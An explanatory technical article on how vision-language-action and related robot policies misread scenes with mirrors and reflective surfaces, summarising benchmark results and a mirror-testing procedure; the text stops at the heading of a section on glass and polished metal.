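# Perceptual grounding errors in vision-language-action models and how to detect them

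## How a robot policy turns images into actions, and where it can misread the scene

A perceptual grounding error occurs when a robot's control software misrepresents the physical scene in a way that changes what the robot does. For example, a gripper might close on the reflection of a cup, or an arm might stop four centimetres short of a drawer handle. Such errors have become harder to trace since robots began to run on large neural networks pretrained on images and text, because these networks seldom output an estimate of where the objects are.

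A policy is the software that chooses a robot's next movement. Three kinds of policy now build on large pretrained models: vision-language-action models (VLAs), world action models and agentic policies. Any of them can misread the camera image, but they differ in how much of the error an observer can notice before the arm moves.

### From camera image to movement

A VLA takes the current images from one or more cameras, a written instruction, and the robot's joint state (its joint angles and gripper opening). It outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movement commands. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy as a conditional probability, π(A | I, ℓ, q), where I is the images, ℓ the instruction, q the joint state, and A a chunk of H successive actions.

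SmolVLA, an open model with about 450 million parameters, outputs 50 actions at a time. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the shift of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it (*Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff*, 2026). A two-armed robot in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has a camera above the arms and one on each wrist, and its policy outputs 25 steps at a time. The cameras record 480 by 640 pixels, but the software shrinks each image to 224 by 224 before passing it to the model. That leaves about one pixel in six, which can make thin details harder to see, such as the bright rim that marks the edge of a glass.

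Inside the VLA, a vision-language model (VLM) trained on pictures paired with text turns the images and the instruction into lists of vectors, and an action module turns those vectors into movements. Some VLAs treat movement as a kind of text. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, sorts each movement number into one of 256 bins and predicts the bin the way a language model predicts the next word (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026, *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*). Most newer models for robot arms use flow matching or the related diffusion method. In flow matching, training blends a recorded chunk of movements a with random noise ε to give (1 − τ)ε + τa, where τ sets the proportion, and the network learns which way to push the blend to get back to a. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and pushes it a few times to produce a usable chunk.

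All the action module's information about the target object comes through the images. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this in one model, MolmoBot, whose action module receives the joint state directly but gets information about the object only through the VLM's features. Training does little to check those features. Developers record demonstrations and adjust the network until it assigns high probability to the demonstrator's movements, given the images and the instruction. For robot data, this objective scores only the movements and has no term for where a glass stands or whether a surface is a mirror.

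*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that older robot software split the job into perception, planning and control, and that engineers could inspect what passed between the modules. Some VLAs write out bounding boxes or depth estimates before they act, but with most, a tester can examine only the images and the movements.

A robot can also misread the scene because its image is out of date. According to Kadam and Parsa, the VLA π0 needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk, yet it can drive an arm at up to 50 commands a second because each chunk holds many commands. The robot therefore moves for a while on an old image. Among the policies in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), WALL-OSS-1.0-Lite predicts 32 steps and plans again after 16, and VPP2 plans again after 24. Most VLAs also keep no record of earlier images, so a glass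 that was visible a second ago is missing from the input once a highlight hides it.

### Policies that predict images and policies that call tools

A world action model predicts future images together with actions. Lu and colleagues separate two designs. In the joint design, one network produces both at once. In the plan-then-act design, a video model first generates images of the task going well, and a second model infers which movements lead from one image to the next. The plan-then-act design can be written as p(o′ | o, ℓ) · p(a | o′, o), where o is the images so far, ℓ the instruction, o′ the predicted images and a the actions. An error in the predicted images carries over into the actions. For example, if the predicted video shows the gripper closing on a cup's reflection, the arm moves toward the mirror.

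An observer could catch such an error by watching the predicted video, but only in systems that generate one while running. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also lists designs that use only a video model's internal features, or that predict images only during training. DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters, replaces its predicted frames with real ones after every chunk so that prediction errors do not accumulate, but this does not help with an error that the real frame can also cause.

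An agentic policy is a general multimodal model that controls the robot by calling motion tools, looking and reasoning between calls. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One tool returns images and joint readings. Another moves the gripper by at most 20 centimetres and 90 degrees per call, then returns fresh images and any gap between the commanded position and the one the arm reached. This gap shows whether the arm reached the commanded position, but cannot by itself show whether that position was correct.

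These general models have quickly caught up with specialised policies. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first of 43 controllers in September 2026 on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. Its success rate was 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the runner-up, the specialised policy DM0.5, and under 1% for the earlier GPT-5.5. On the tasks that test precision, however, DM0.5 scored 16.8% and GPT-6 Astra only 4.0%.

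Other designs combine two models. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the VLA π0.5 proposes 50 steps, and GPT-6 Astra either runs the first few or substitutes its own correction; 85.6% of the executed steps followed π0.5. According to Kadam and Parsa, Google's Gemini 4 models instead control robot arms by writing and running code.

### Perceptual grounding errors and other failures

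Suppose a robot is told to "pick up the glass", and the table holds a glass, a mug and a bottle, with a mirror behind them. The robot can fail in at least four ways.

| Error | What the robot does | What it still got right |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual grounding error | Reaches for the glass in the mirror, or closes the gripper in front of the real one | The kind of object, and a smooth motion |
| Language error | Picks up the mug | Where the mug and the glass stand |
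| Control error | Arrives at the glass and knocks it over with a jerky final movement | The object and its place |
| Planning error | Takes a straight path to the glass and hits the bottle on the way | The object, its place and a smooth motion |

The outcome alone is often not enough to distinguish a perception error from an execution error. An empty grasp, in which the gripper closes and lifts nothing, can result from a wrong estimate of the object's position or from fingers that closed too late.

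Three episodes from Zhou and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra show how the fix that works can suggest why the model failed. In the first, the model went for a bowl on top of a cabinet when the instruction referred to the bowl in the drawer. A written description of the steps corrected this, which suggests a language error. In the second, the model moved too far towards a drawer handle and hit the corner of the cabinet. It reached the handle when given a depth map, so this looks like a perceptual grounding error. In the third, it kept trying to grasp a mug from above while a microwave door blocked the way. Recorded movements from a similar scene gave it a better approach, which points to a planning error. These are single illustrated cases, and a description or a depth map may help for more than one reason.

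### Affordances, real and false

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, defines the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal". Affordances depend on the body as well as the object. In Gibson's account, an object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. For a robot, the limit is the width of the open gripper.

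Gibson also discusses how perception of affordances goes wrong, using two examples that involve glass. In the first, an adult mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it; "a little dirt on the surface, or highlights, would have saved him." In the second, experimenters extended a sturdy sheet of glass over the edge of a drop. Many crawling infants would not venture onto the glass when they could see the drop beneath it, even though they had patted it and could feel a solid surface.

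Gibson called this "misinformation for affordances". *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991), a paper on interface design, separates what an object allows from the information available about it. An affordance is perceptible if there is information to reveal it and hidden if there is not. A "false affordance" is one that the information suggests but that does not exist, and people may try to act on it. Gaver's example is a door handle that suggests pulling when the door may be locked.

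For a robot, a false affordance is an action that the scene appears to allow but does not. The cup in the mirror looks graspable, but there is no cup there. Gibson's glass door is another example, because it looks like an opening the robot could pass through. A hidden affordance is the reverse, an action that the scene allows but gives little sign of, such as picking up a clear tumbler that barely shows up in the image. A tester needs scenes of both kinds, because a policy that ignores every doubtful object would pass the first kind and fail the second.

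### What a single colour image leaves open

A simple camera maps a point at sideways offset X and distance Z to the image position x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a 10-centimetre glass at half a metre has the same outline in the image as a 20-centimetre vase of the same shape at one metre. *ExStereo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls recovering metric distance from a single colour image inherently ill-posed. *DINOcular* (2026) argues that further training on colour images cannot fully remove the problem.

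Models can estimate distance fairly well from cues such as the usual size of a glass or the spot where its base meets the table. Given the camera's parameters, GPT-6 Astra estimated distances in three of Zhou and colleagues' tasks with average errors of 1.9, 3.8 and 3.4 centimetres. Half the width of a drinking glass is about 3.5 centimetres, so errors of this size can make a robot miss its grasp. In a separate comparison on four tasks, the model completed 19 of 40 trials with colour images alone, 24 with the camera's parameters added, and 27 with a true depth map from the simulator. The improvement makes sense, but 40 trials are too few to estimate its size precisely.

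Extra cameras help less than one might expect. Two views of a point can in principle determine its distance, but VLAs usually pass each view through an encoder made for single images, as Liu and colleagues note, and must still infer scale from appearance. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a VLA that also receives each camera's field of view, which helps determine the direction from the camera to the point each pixel shows, but not the distance to that point.

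A pixel also doesn't record the path the light took to the camera. An object reflected in a flat mirror appears as far behind the mirror as it really is in front, so an image of a mirror can look the same as an image of an opening into a second, reversed room. With clear glass, nearly all the light comes from whatever is behind it, and only highlights, dirt and distortion near the edges reveal the glass.

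Brightness is similarly ambiguous. A matte surface reflects roughly the light that falls on it times the fraction it reflects, so a white table in deep shadow and a grey mat in full light can send the same amount of light to the camera. People can usually identify a shadow from its soft edge or from a nearby object with a matching outline.

A policy has to learn such cues from its training data, and until recently few people checked whether it had. Poria and colleagues listed reflections among the conditions that VLA evaluations still left out. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* has since reported that a plain mirror is enough to make current policies fail.

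### How depth cameras measure distance, and how they fail

A stereo camera takes two pictures through lenses a known distance apart, the baseline B. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures its sideways shift, the disparity d. The distance to the point is then Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length. Disparity shrinks with distance, so a matching error of fixed size causes a larger error in Z for points further away, growing roughly with the square of the distance.

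Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured the depth noise of a robot's wrist camera with an 18-millimetre baseline. The noise grew from 0.17 millimetres at a distance of 12.5 centimetres to 2.71 millimetres at 62.5 centimetres, which is ample precision for picking up a glass. But the camera returned no value for 17.5% of the pixels at the nearest distances and for up to 22.1% in the middle of the range. These gaps, called depth holes, appear where the software finds no reliable match, for instance on a blank surface or at a spot that only one lens can see.

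A time-of-flight camera sends out infrared light and times its return. The distance is Z = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. One centimetre of distance adds only about 67 trillionths of a second, so many of these cameras make the light flicker and measure the lag in the returning flicker. At 100 million cycles a second, the lag repeats every 1.5 metres, and an object at 1.8 metres can read as 0.3 metres unless the camera checks with a second frequency. Light that bounces around a corner before it returns makes surfaces look too far away. At the edge of an object, one pixel may collect light from both the object and the background and produce a point in the empty space between them.

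| Surface | Stereo camera | Time-of-flight camera |
|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | Distance of whatever lies behind it, or no value | Distance of the background, a blend of glass and background, or no value |
| Mirror | Distance of the reflected object, as if behind the mirror | The same, or no value if too little light comes back |
| Blank, evenly lit wall | No value, or a chance match | Usually correct |
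| Matte black cloth | Correct if the cloth has visible texture | Often no value, because the cloth absorbs the light |

Adding a second sensor therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid being misled by a mirror, because the colour and depth images can both show a cup that is not there. Liu and colleagues point to newer stereo networks that handle clear and shiny surfaces better by using what they learned from large image collections. However, some of their output is informed guesswork, and a wrong guess leaves no hole in the depth image to signal a problem.

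### Depth input in 2026

Most VLAs have no depth measurements. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues still described most of these models as running on single-view colour images, and in November Rasool and colleagues wrote that learned policies rely primarily on colour, though the use of depth maps and point clouds is increasing. The GPT-6 Astra agent in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* receives colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, but no depth data. One reason is that robot developers reuse general-purpose vision networks, which, according to *DINOcular*, are still trained almost exclusively on colour images.

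*PointACT* (2026) divides VLAs that supplement colour images into two groups. Some add depth that a network predicts from the colour image, and others add sensor measurements. The difference matters for grounding errors because predicted depth, though it may help a policy make better use of the image, comes from the same pixels. A network that mistakes a reflection for a cup will assign the reflection a cup's distance.

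Measured depth can bring large gains. Liu and colleagues added a stereo module to π0.5 and raised its average success rate on ten simulated tasks from 51.2% to 76.4%. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 16 to 50 out of 60 trials. Without an extra round of training on stereo data, the simulated success rate was 62.8%, so the module alone accounts for a little under half of the improvement in simulation. Rasool and colleagues found that holes in a real sensor's depth data can cancel the benefit.

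## Testing a policy with mirrors and reflective tabletops

A mirror is a good test of perceptual grounding because the tester can calculate exactly where an object's reflection appears, using a short formula. The tester can then compare that position with the place the robot reaches for.

### Where a reflection appears

A flat mirror reverses a single direction, the one that runs straight into its surface. Suppose the mirror lies in the plane n·x = d, where n is a vector of length one at right angles to the surface. A point p then has its image at

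p′ = p − 2(n·p − d)n,

which is as far behind the surface as p is in front of it. A cup 10 centimetres from an upright mirror has an image 20 centimetres from the cup. A point 3 centimetres above a mirrored table has an image 3 centimetres below the tabletop. Oregon State University's *Plane Mirrors*, part of an introductory physics text, defines an image as the appearance of an object at a place where the object is not.

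The formula does not include the camera's position, so the cup's image is at the same point in space for every camera that can see it. A second camera therefore does not expose the reflection. If the head camera and a wrist camera both see the cup in the mirror, their views are consistent with a cup 10 centimetres behind the glass. Software that builds 3D models from many photographs has the same problem. *Practical High-Fidelity Novel-View Synthesis of Mounted Lepidoptera* (2026), a paper on imaging butterflies and moths, reports that without special handling such software reconstructs the reflection as real geometry behind the mirror. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) also reports duplicated geometry.

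Other cues do reveal a reflection, such as the mirror's frame, reversed lettering, or the robot's own arm coming from the wrong side. Motion can also reveal one. When a gripper lifts a cup 5 centimetres off a mirrored table, the cup's reflection sinks by 5 centimetres, so the gap between them grows by 10. A policy that keeps no earlier camera images cannot use this motion cue.

Two mirrors at right angles produce three images of each object, one in each mirror and a third from light that bounces off both. Lettering reads correctly in the third image because the second reflection undoes the reversal from the first.

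Reflections also carry useful information. *Reflect3r* (2025) treats a mirror as a second, virtual camera and uses it to reconstruct a scene in 3D from one photograph. A capable robot would ignore a cup's reflection when it could see the real cup, and use the reflection to find the cup when something blocked its direct view.

### The RoboDojo-Mirror benchmark

In November 2026, a team at Peking University presented RoboDojo-Mirror in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*. RoboDojo-Mirror adds mirrors to the scenes of eight tasks from *RoboDojo* (2026), the simulated benchmark that GPT-6 Astra led in September. The team chose varied tasks on which leading policies do well, because a policy that already fails a task has no room to get worse.

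WALL-OSS-1.0-Lite is a VLA, and VPP2 and Awomo-0.5 are world action models. Like these three, Rex-M1 Preview was pretrained for robot control. GPT-6 Astra runs as an agentic policy. All five policies receive colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras. Nobody retrained them for mirrors or told them that a mirror was present.

Each task runs in four versions:

- the original scene, without a mirror
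- one upright mirror along an edge of the table, facing the work area
- two upright mirrors along adjacent edges, at right angles to each other
- a tabletop of the usual size and height with a mirror finish

Within a policy and task, the objects and the robot start in the same positions in all four versions. Four of the policies ran five layouts with three random seeds each, or 120 episodes per version across the eight tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran each layout once, for 40 episodes per version. The average drop is

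D = [(S₀ − S₁) + (S₀ − S₂) + (S₀ − S₃)] / 3,

where S₀ is the success rate without a mirror and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the rates in the three mirror versions. Each rate gives the eight tasks equal weight. For GPT-6 Astra the three differences are 2.5, 12.5 and 17.5 points, so D is 10.8.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
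| WALL-OSS-1.0-Lite | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 (38.3 to 55.3) |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 (34.2 to 46.9) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 (42.2 to 58.1) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 (48.3 to 65.0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 (1.7 to 20.0) |

Every policy did worse in every mirror version. The team computed the intervals by resampling the five layouts within each task 20,000 times, so the intervals account for chance variation in object placement but not for the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's drop with one mirror was one episode out of 40.

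The table is a poor basis for ranking the policies, as the team warns, because the policies were tested under different conditions. GPT-6 Astra could make up to 100 decisions per episode, received a new observation after each movement, retained the history of the whole episode, and had a written description of each task and its scoring. The other policies executed 8 to 24 steps between observations. GPT-6 Astra's smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that larger models handle mirrors better.

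The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives success rates without a mirror and with the mirrored tabletop, rounded to whole percentages.

| Task | WALL-OSS | VPP2 | Awomo-0.5 | Rex-M1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover blocks with cups | 100 → 0 | 100 → 60 | 100 → 13 | 100 → 0 | 40 → 20 |
| Fold clothes | 87 → 73 | 80 → 73 | 87 → 0 | 93 → 7 | 100 → 60 |
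| Pick up objects | 73 → 60 | 7 → 0 | 67 → 20 | 47 → 7 | 100 → 60 |
| Press buttons by number | 7 → 0 | 93 → 47 | 27 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 80 → 60 |
| Insert tubes | 20 → 0 | 93 → 13 | 73 → 33 | 67 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Swap T-shaped objects | 100 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 0 | 20 → 40 |
| Stack blocks | 60 → 7 | 100 → 0 | 67 → 0 | 27 → 0 | 100 → 80 |
| Stack bowls | 93 → 60 | 100 → 27 | 67 → 13 | 80 → 20 | 80 → 60 |

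On a mirror, WALL-OSS could still fold clothes but could no longer do the T-swapping task at all, and Awomo-0.5 could no longer fold clothes at all. With one upright mirror, all five policies scored 0% on covering blocks, although four of them had scored 100% without it. A few scores rose. VPP2, for example, folded clothes in 80% of episodes without a mirror and in 100% with two. Each score comes from 15 episodes, or five for GPT-6 Astra, so individual scores are too noisy to interpret closely.

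### Separating the reflection from the obstacle

An upright mirror is also an obstacle at the edge of the workspace. The robot can bump into it, and a policy may fail just because the object is unfamiliar. To separate these effects from those of the reflection, the team reran WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with the mirrors replaced by matte panels of the same size in a light granite texture. Each mirror episode had a matching panel episode with the same layout and seed.

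The results come as counts of pairs in which only one twin failed. With one surface, WALL-OSS failed only at the mirror in 9 of 120 pairs and only at the panel in 4. With two surfaces the counts were 25 and 2. For Awomo-0.5 they were 16 and 7 with one surface, and 42 and 3 with two. Added to the success rates in the mirror scenes, these counts imply the following rates for the panels:

| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Matte panel | Mirror |
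|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one surface | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two surfaces | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one surface | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two surfaces | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

Reflections account for little of the performance drop from a single mirror. A matte panel lowered WALL-OSS's performance by 41.7 points and Awomo-0.5's by 37.5. Making the panel reflective lowered performance by another 4.2 and 7.5 points, respectively. Reflections made a large difference only with two mirrors, where they lowered performance by 19.2 points for WALL-OSS and 32.5 for Awomo-0.5. A tester who compared only "mirror" with "no mirror" would have wrongly attributed the whole single-mirror drop of about 45 points to reflections.

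From the panels, the team concludes only that collisions alone do not explain the failures. It looked at mirror-specific failures, where the policy succeeded with nothing added and with the panel but failed with the mirror. Between 50% and 88% of these happened without the robot touching either surface, though the 88% comes from only 8 failures, 7 of them without contact. Pooling both policies and both set-ups gives 47 out of 77, or 61%. The contact record registers even a very light touch by any part of the robot, but it leaves out the objects, so a block in the gripper that hits the glass does not count as contact.

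Another comparison uses only pairs in which the policy had succeeded with nothing added and touched neither the mirror nor the panel. With two surfaces, mirror-only failures outnumbered panel-only failures by 11 to 1 for WALL-OSS and 20 to 2 for Awomo-0.5, differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. With one surface, the counts were 7 to 2 and 9 to 5, which could well be due to chance.

The mirrored tabletop has no matching panel. It leaves the table in place and adds no obstacle to control for, but it does change how the table looks, and a policy might do worse on any unfamiliar tabletop. A matte top in a new colour would test this, but the team did not run one. The steepest fall in the benchmark, Rex-M1 Preview's from 66.7% to 4.2%, therefore lacks a control for the table's changed appearance.

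### Empty grasps on a mirrored table

Three diagnostic experiments examine how the policies fail. The first counts episodes with empty grasps on a mirrored tabletop in three tasks: inserting tubes, stacking blocks and throwing away a bottle. An episode has an empty grasp if the gripper closes and rises 2 centimetres or more with no target object between its fingers, even once.

| Policy | Success, normal → mirrored table | Episodes with an empty grasp | Episodes per table |
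|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 97.8% → 4.4% | 0.0% → 95.6% | 45 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 80.0% → 26.7% | 8.9% → 17.8% | 45 |
| WALL-OSS | 60.0% → 28.9% | 24.4% → 40.0% | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3% → 33.3% | 13.3% → 26.7% | 15 |

VPP2 nearly always failed in the same way on the mirror. It made an empty grasp in 43 of 45 episodes, across all three tasks, but never made one on a normal table. The other policies failed in more than one way. Awomo-0.5 succeeded at stacking blocks in 10 of 15 episodes on the normal table and in none on the mirror, yet its empty grasps also fell, from two to none. In 12 of the 15 mirror episodes, it closed the gripper with no lift afterward, compared with one on the normal table. Such closings are a weak sign of trouble, because they also occurred in all of Awomo-0.5's successful bottle episodes on the normal table.

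GPT-6 Astra completed 5 of 15 episodes on each table. But episodes with an empty grasp rose from 2 to 4, and episodes in which a lift did not reliably bring the object along rose from 9 to 11. These differences are small, but they illustrate how a policy that retries can fumble more without its success rate changing, which a tester who logs only success would miss.

### Pushing an object that touches its reflection

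In the second diagnostic, a T-shaped block touches an upright mirror, so that the block and its reflection form one outline. Depending on the block's orientation, the outline resembles a cross, the letter I or the Greek letter Π. The robot has to push the block away from the mirror. It succeeds if the block moves at least 10 millimetres, stays flat on the table, and shows a visible gap from its reflection for half a second. The gap widens by two millimetres for every millimetre the block moves away from the mirror.

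GPT-6 Astra separated the two in all 15 runs. It tended to touch the mirror, change its approach and try again. VPP2 succeeded in 8 of 15 runs with the I shape and none with the other two shapes. With the Π shape, it moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre but touched the mirror almost 12 times per run. WALL-OSS succeeded in 12 of 15 runs with the I, 6 of 15 with the Π and none with the cross. The block lies differently in each case, so the shapes differ in how easily a gripper can get at it as well as in how they look.

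The team also tested whether the joined outline caused VPP2's failures. They put a matte patch over the place where block and reflection meet to break up the outline, but VPP2 did no better. It still succeeded in 0 of 5 runs with the cross and 0 of 5 with the Π, and its successes with the I fell from 5 of 5 to 3 of 5. The team then switched off collisions between robot and mirror in the simulator, so that the arm could pass through the glass. VPP2 now succeeded in all 30 runs, with or without the patch.

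### When the main camera sees only reflections

The third diagnostic tests whether a policy can use a mirror. In the block-covering task, a raised board hides the blocks and cups from the head camera's direct view, but their reflections are visible in a mirror. The team tried the original instruction, a version with a one-sentence hint that the visible objects are virtual images, and a version with a fuller description of the scene.

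WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 touched a real cup in at most 27% of episodes and never completed the task, whatever the instruction. These failures reveal little about how the models handle hidden objects, because both had already scored 0% on the same task with one mirror and nothing hidden. GPT-6 Astra touched a cup in every episode. It completed the task in one of five runs with the original instruction, none with the short hint and one with the full description, compared with two of five in the ordinary scene without a mirror. Its wrist cameras had a direct view of some of the objects, so it may have touched the cups without using the reflections.

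### Do the robots reach for the reflections?

The team sorts failures that do not come from collisions into two kinds. In phantom targeting, the robot acts toward the reflected object as if it were there. In spatial mislocalization, it acts at the wrong place relative to the real object, without clear signs of aiming at a reflection. The second category includes every non-collision failure not classified as phantom targeting, so the count for each depends on how closely one looks for signs of aiming.

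The team claims only that the behaviour is "consistent with" phantom targeting, and the caution is justified. Its main evidence is time spent in contact, compared across pairs of runs in which the robot failed with two mirrors, succeeded with two panels, and touched a surface in both. WALL-OSS spent 1.85 times as large a share of the episode against the mirrors as against the panels, and Awomo-0.5 spent 6.83 times as large a share. An arm that keeps reaching for a cup that appears to be behind the glass would produce this pattern. But the comparison covers only six and seven pairs, respectively. An arm stuck against a surface will also usually fail, whatever the cause, so one would expect longer contact in the failed mirror runs anyway.

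Contact counts do not show that reflections generally attract the grippers, though the counts are a crude measure because a long press counts as one contact. Across all matched runs, the grippers made 1,246 separate contacts with mirrors and 1,156 with panels. Mirrors received about twice as many contacts as panels in stacking blocks, stacking bowls and covering blocks. Panels received more in inserting tubes, swapping T-shaped objects and folding clothes, with over six times as many in folding.

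The best test of the idea is VPP2's pushing runs with collisions switched off. If VPP2 had been aiming at the T's reflection, the gripper should have passed through the glass and pushed at nothing, but the real block came free every time. To push a block away from a mirror, a gripper has to get behind the block, into the space the mirror occupies. VPP2 therefore more likely aimed at the real block and did not account for the mirror as an obstacle, which is close to the team's own reading. This isn't quite conclusive, since a gripper that reached through the mirror for the reflection might drag the real block along on its way back. The result also covers only one policy in one task.

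The position the policy commands the gripper to go to would settle the question, because the policy can command a point behind the glass even though the arm can't reach it. All the policies except Awomo-0.5 output target positions for the gripper, and for Awomo-0.5 one can calculate them from the joint angles. A run of commands to a point 10 centimetres behind the mirror, exactly where the cup's image lies, would be direct evidence of phantom targeting.

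### Real robots

The same team tested two policies, the VLA π0.5 and a world action model called FastWAM, on a real Franka arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Each policy had 10 trials per task and condition, using the same five layouts throughout.

| Task | π0.5: no mirror / upright / tabletop | FastWAM: no mirror / upright / tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Put produce in a basket | 90% / 90% / 60% | 80% / 60% / 40% |
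| Stack two blocks | 80% / 30% / 0% | 80% / 0% / 0% |
| Turn over a bracket | 90% / 70% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| Insert a cylinder | 50% / 20% / 0% | 20% / 20% / 0% |
| All tasks | 77.5% / 52.5% / 27.5% | 60.0% / 30.0% / 10.0% |

Both policies lost 50 points on the mirrored tabletop, far more than chance would produce in 40 trials per condition. The simulated results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk in how the simulator draws mirrors. Performance fell most on tasks that need precision. The basket task allows an error of several centimetres, and π0.5 still hit the basket in 6 of 10 trials, but neither policy stacked any blocks on the mirror.

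The real-robot trials had no matte panels. In simulation, a matte panel caused most of the drop that a single upright mirror did, so the real drops of 25 and 30 points with an upright mirror may also be largely due to adding an unfamiliar object.

### Asking models about mirrors

*ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests general multimodal models on questions about what they see in simulated rooms. The models can move around for up to 30 steps before answering. Three of the 29 question types involve mirrors. In each, the model starts roughly 2 metres in front of a mirror standing on the floor.

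The first kind of question shows one object, either only in the mirror or only directly, and the model must identify which. The second shows two objects in the mirror, and the model must identify which of the real objects is closer. The third shows three identical objects in a row, and the model must identify which one appears in the mirror. Guessing would score about 50% on the first two kinds and 33% on the third.

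| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or reflected? | 70.3% | 64.9% | 96.0% |
| Which is closer? | 54.8% | 44.2% | 84.1% |
| Which one is in the mirror? | 52.3% | 42.0% | 89.8% |

On many of the benchmark's other questions, the models failed because they did not move to a useful viewpoint. When Hong and colleagues supplied the best views, GPT-5's score on packing objects into containers rose from 42.5% to 95.0%. The best views added only 3 to 5 points on the mirror questions, so the models' trouble there was in interpreting the image. Gemini 3.1 averaged 47.2% on the three mirror questions with a single image, the same as when the researchers supplied only the question's text. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similar confusion in photographs of real mirrors, and depth images did not help.

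A second benchmark, *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence of phantom targeting. It adapts the mirror test that psychologists use with animals and infants. A simulated body with a mark on it faces a mirror, and the model has to steer a hand to the mark in small steps. People succeeded every time. When told that there was a mirror, GPT-4.1 covered 60% of the distance on average. In the same scenes without that information, the hand ended up much further from the mark than it had started. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same reversal. A hand moving at random would end up roughly where it began, so these models were steering toward something, and Guo and colleagues report that failing models persistently steer toward the body in the mirror.

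This is better evidence of phantom targeting than anything in RoboDojo-Mirror, because the scene stays the same and only the text changes. However, it comes from older general models that steered a hand in six fixed directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 also have successors by now, so their scores may not hold for current models.

### Running the test

The procedure below follows RoboDojo-Mirror, with matte controls in every mirror condition and a record of where the policy was aiming.

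1. Choose tasks that the policy completes in at least 60% of trials without a mirror. Include one that needs precision, such as stacking blocks. Fix the model version, the instruction, the cameras and the time limit.
2. Mark at least five starting layouts on the table so that you can reproduce each one. More layouts are worth more than repeats of the same layout.
3. Prepare a mirror and a matte panel of the same size. For the tabletop test, prepare a mirror sheet and two matte sheets of the same thickness, one in the table's usual colour and one in a new colour. Acrylic mirrors are safer than glass around a moving arm.
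4. Place the upright mirror where the arm can do the task without touching it, and keep the objects at least 10 centimetres away from it. On a mirrored table, use tall objects that the robot grasps high up. A grasp point 10 centimetres above the surface is 20 centimetres from its image, which makes the two easy to tell apart.
5. Measure the plane of the mirror and calculate the image p′ of each grasp point p. Look through every camera the policy uses and note which ones show the object, its reflection or both.
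6. Run every layout in every condition, in mixed order, so that a drifting camera or a worn gripper does not affect one condition more than another. With 40 trials per condition and success rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 22 points between two conditions. With 120 trials it is about 13 points.
7. Log the commanded gripper position, the actual position, the gripper opening and any contact with the mirror. Count contacts by objects in the gripper as well.
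8. For each failed grasp, compare the commanded closing position with p and p′. Count it as phantom targeting if the command lies behind the mirror's surface and within about 3 centimetres of p′. Count it as spatial mislocalization if it is far from both. If the command was close to p and the grasp still failed, look for a control error.
9. Subtract the success rate with the matte panel from the rate with nothing added to get the cost of the obstacle. Subtract the rate with the mirror from the rate with the panel to get the cost of the reflection. For the tabletop, use the sheet in the usual colour as the baseline and the sheet in the new colour as the panel. Give the number of layout pairs in which only one of the two runs failed, so that readers can see how many episodes each difference rests on.

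## Testing a policy with glass and polished metal

A mirror makes an object appear in the wrong place in the camera image. An empty drinking glass shows mostly the tabletop behind it. Polished steel is opaque, but it reflects a distorted image of the room. Glass and polished steel can both make a robot miss, but for different reasons, so a tester needs to try them separately.

### What the camera records

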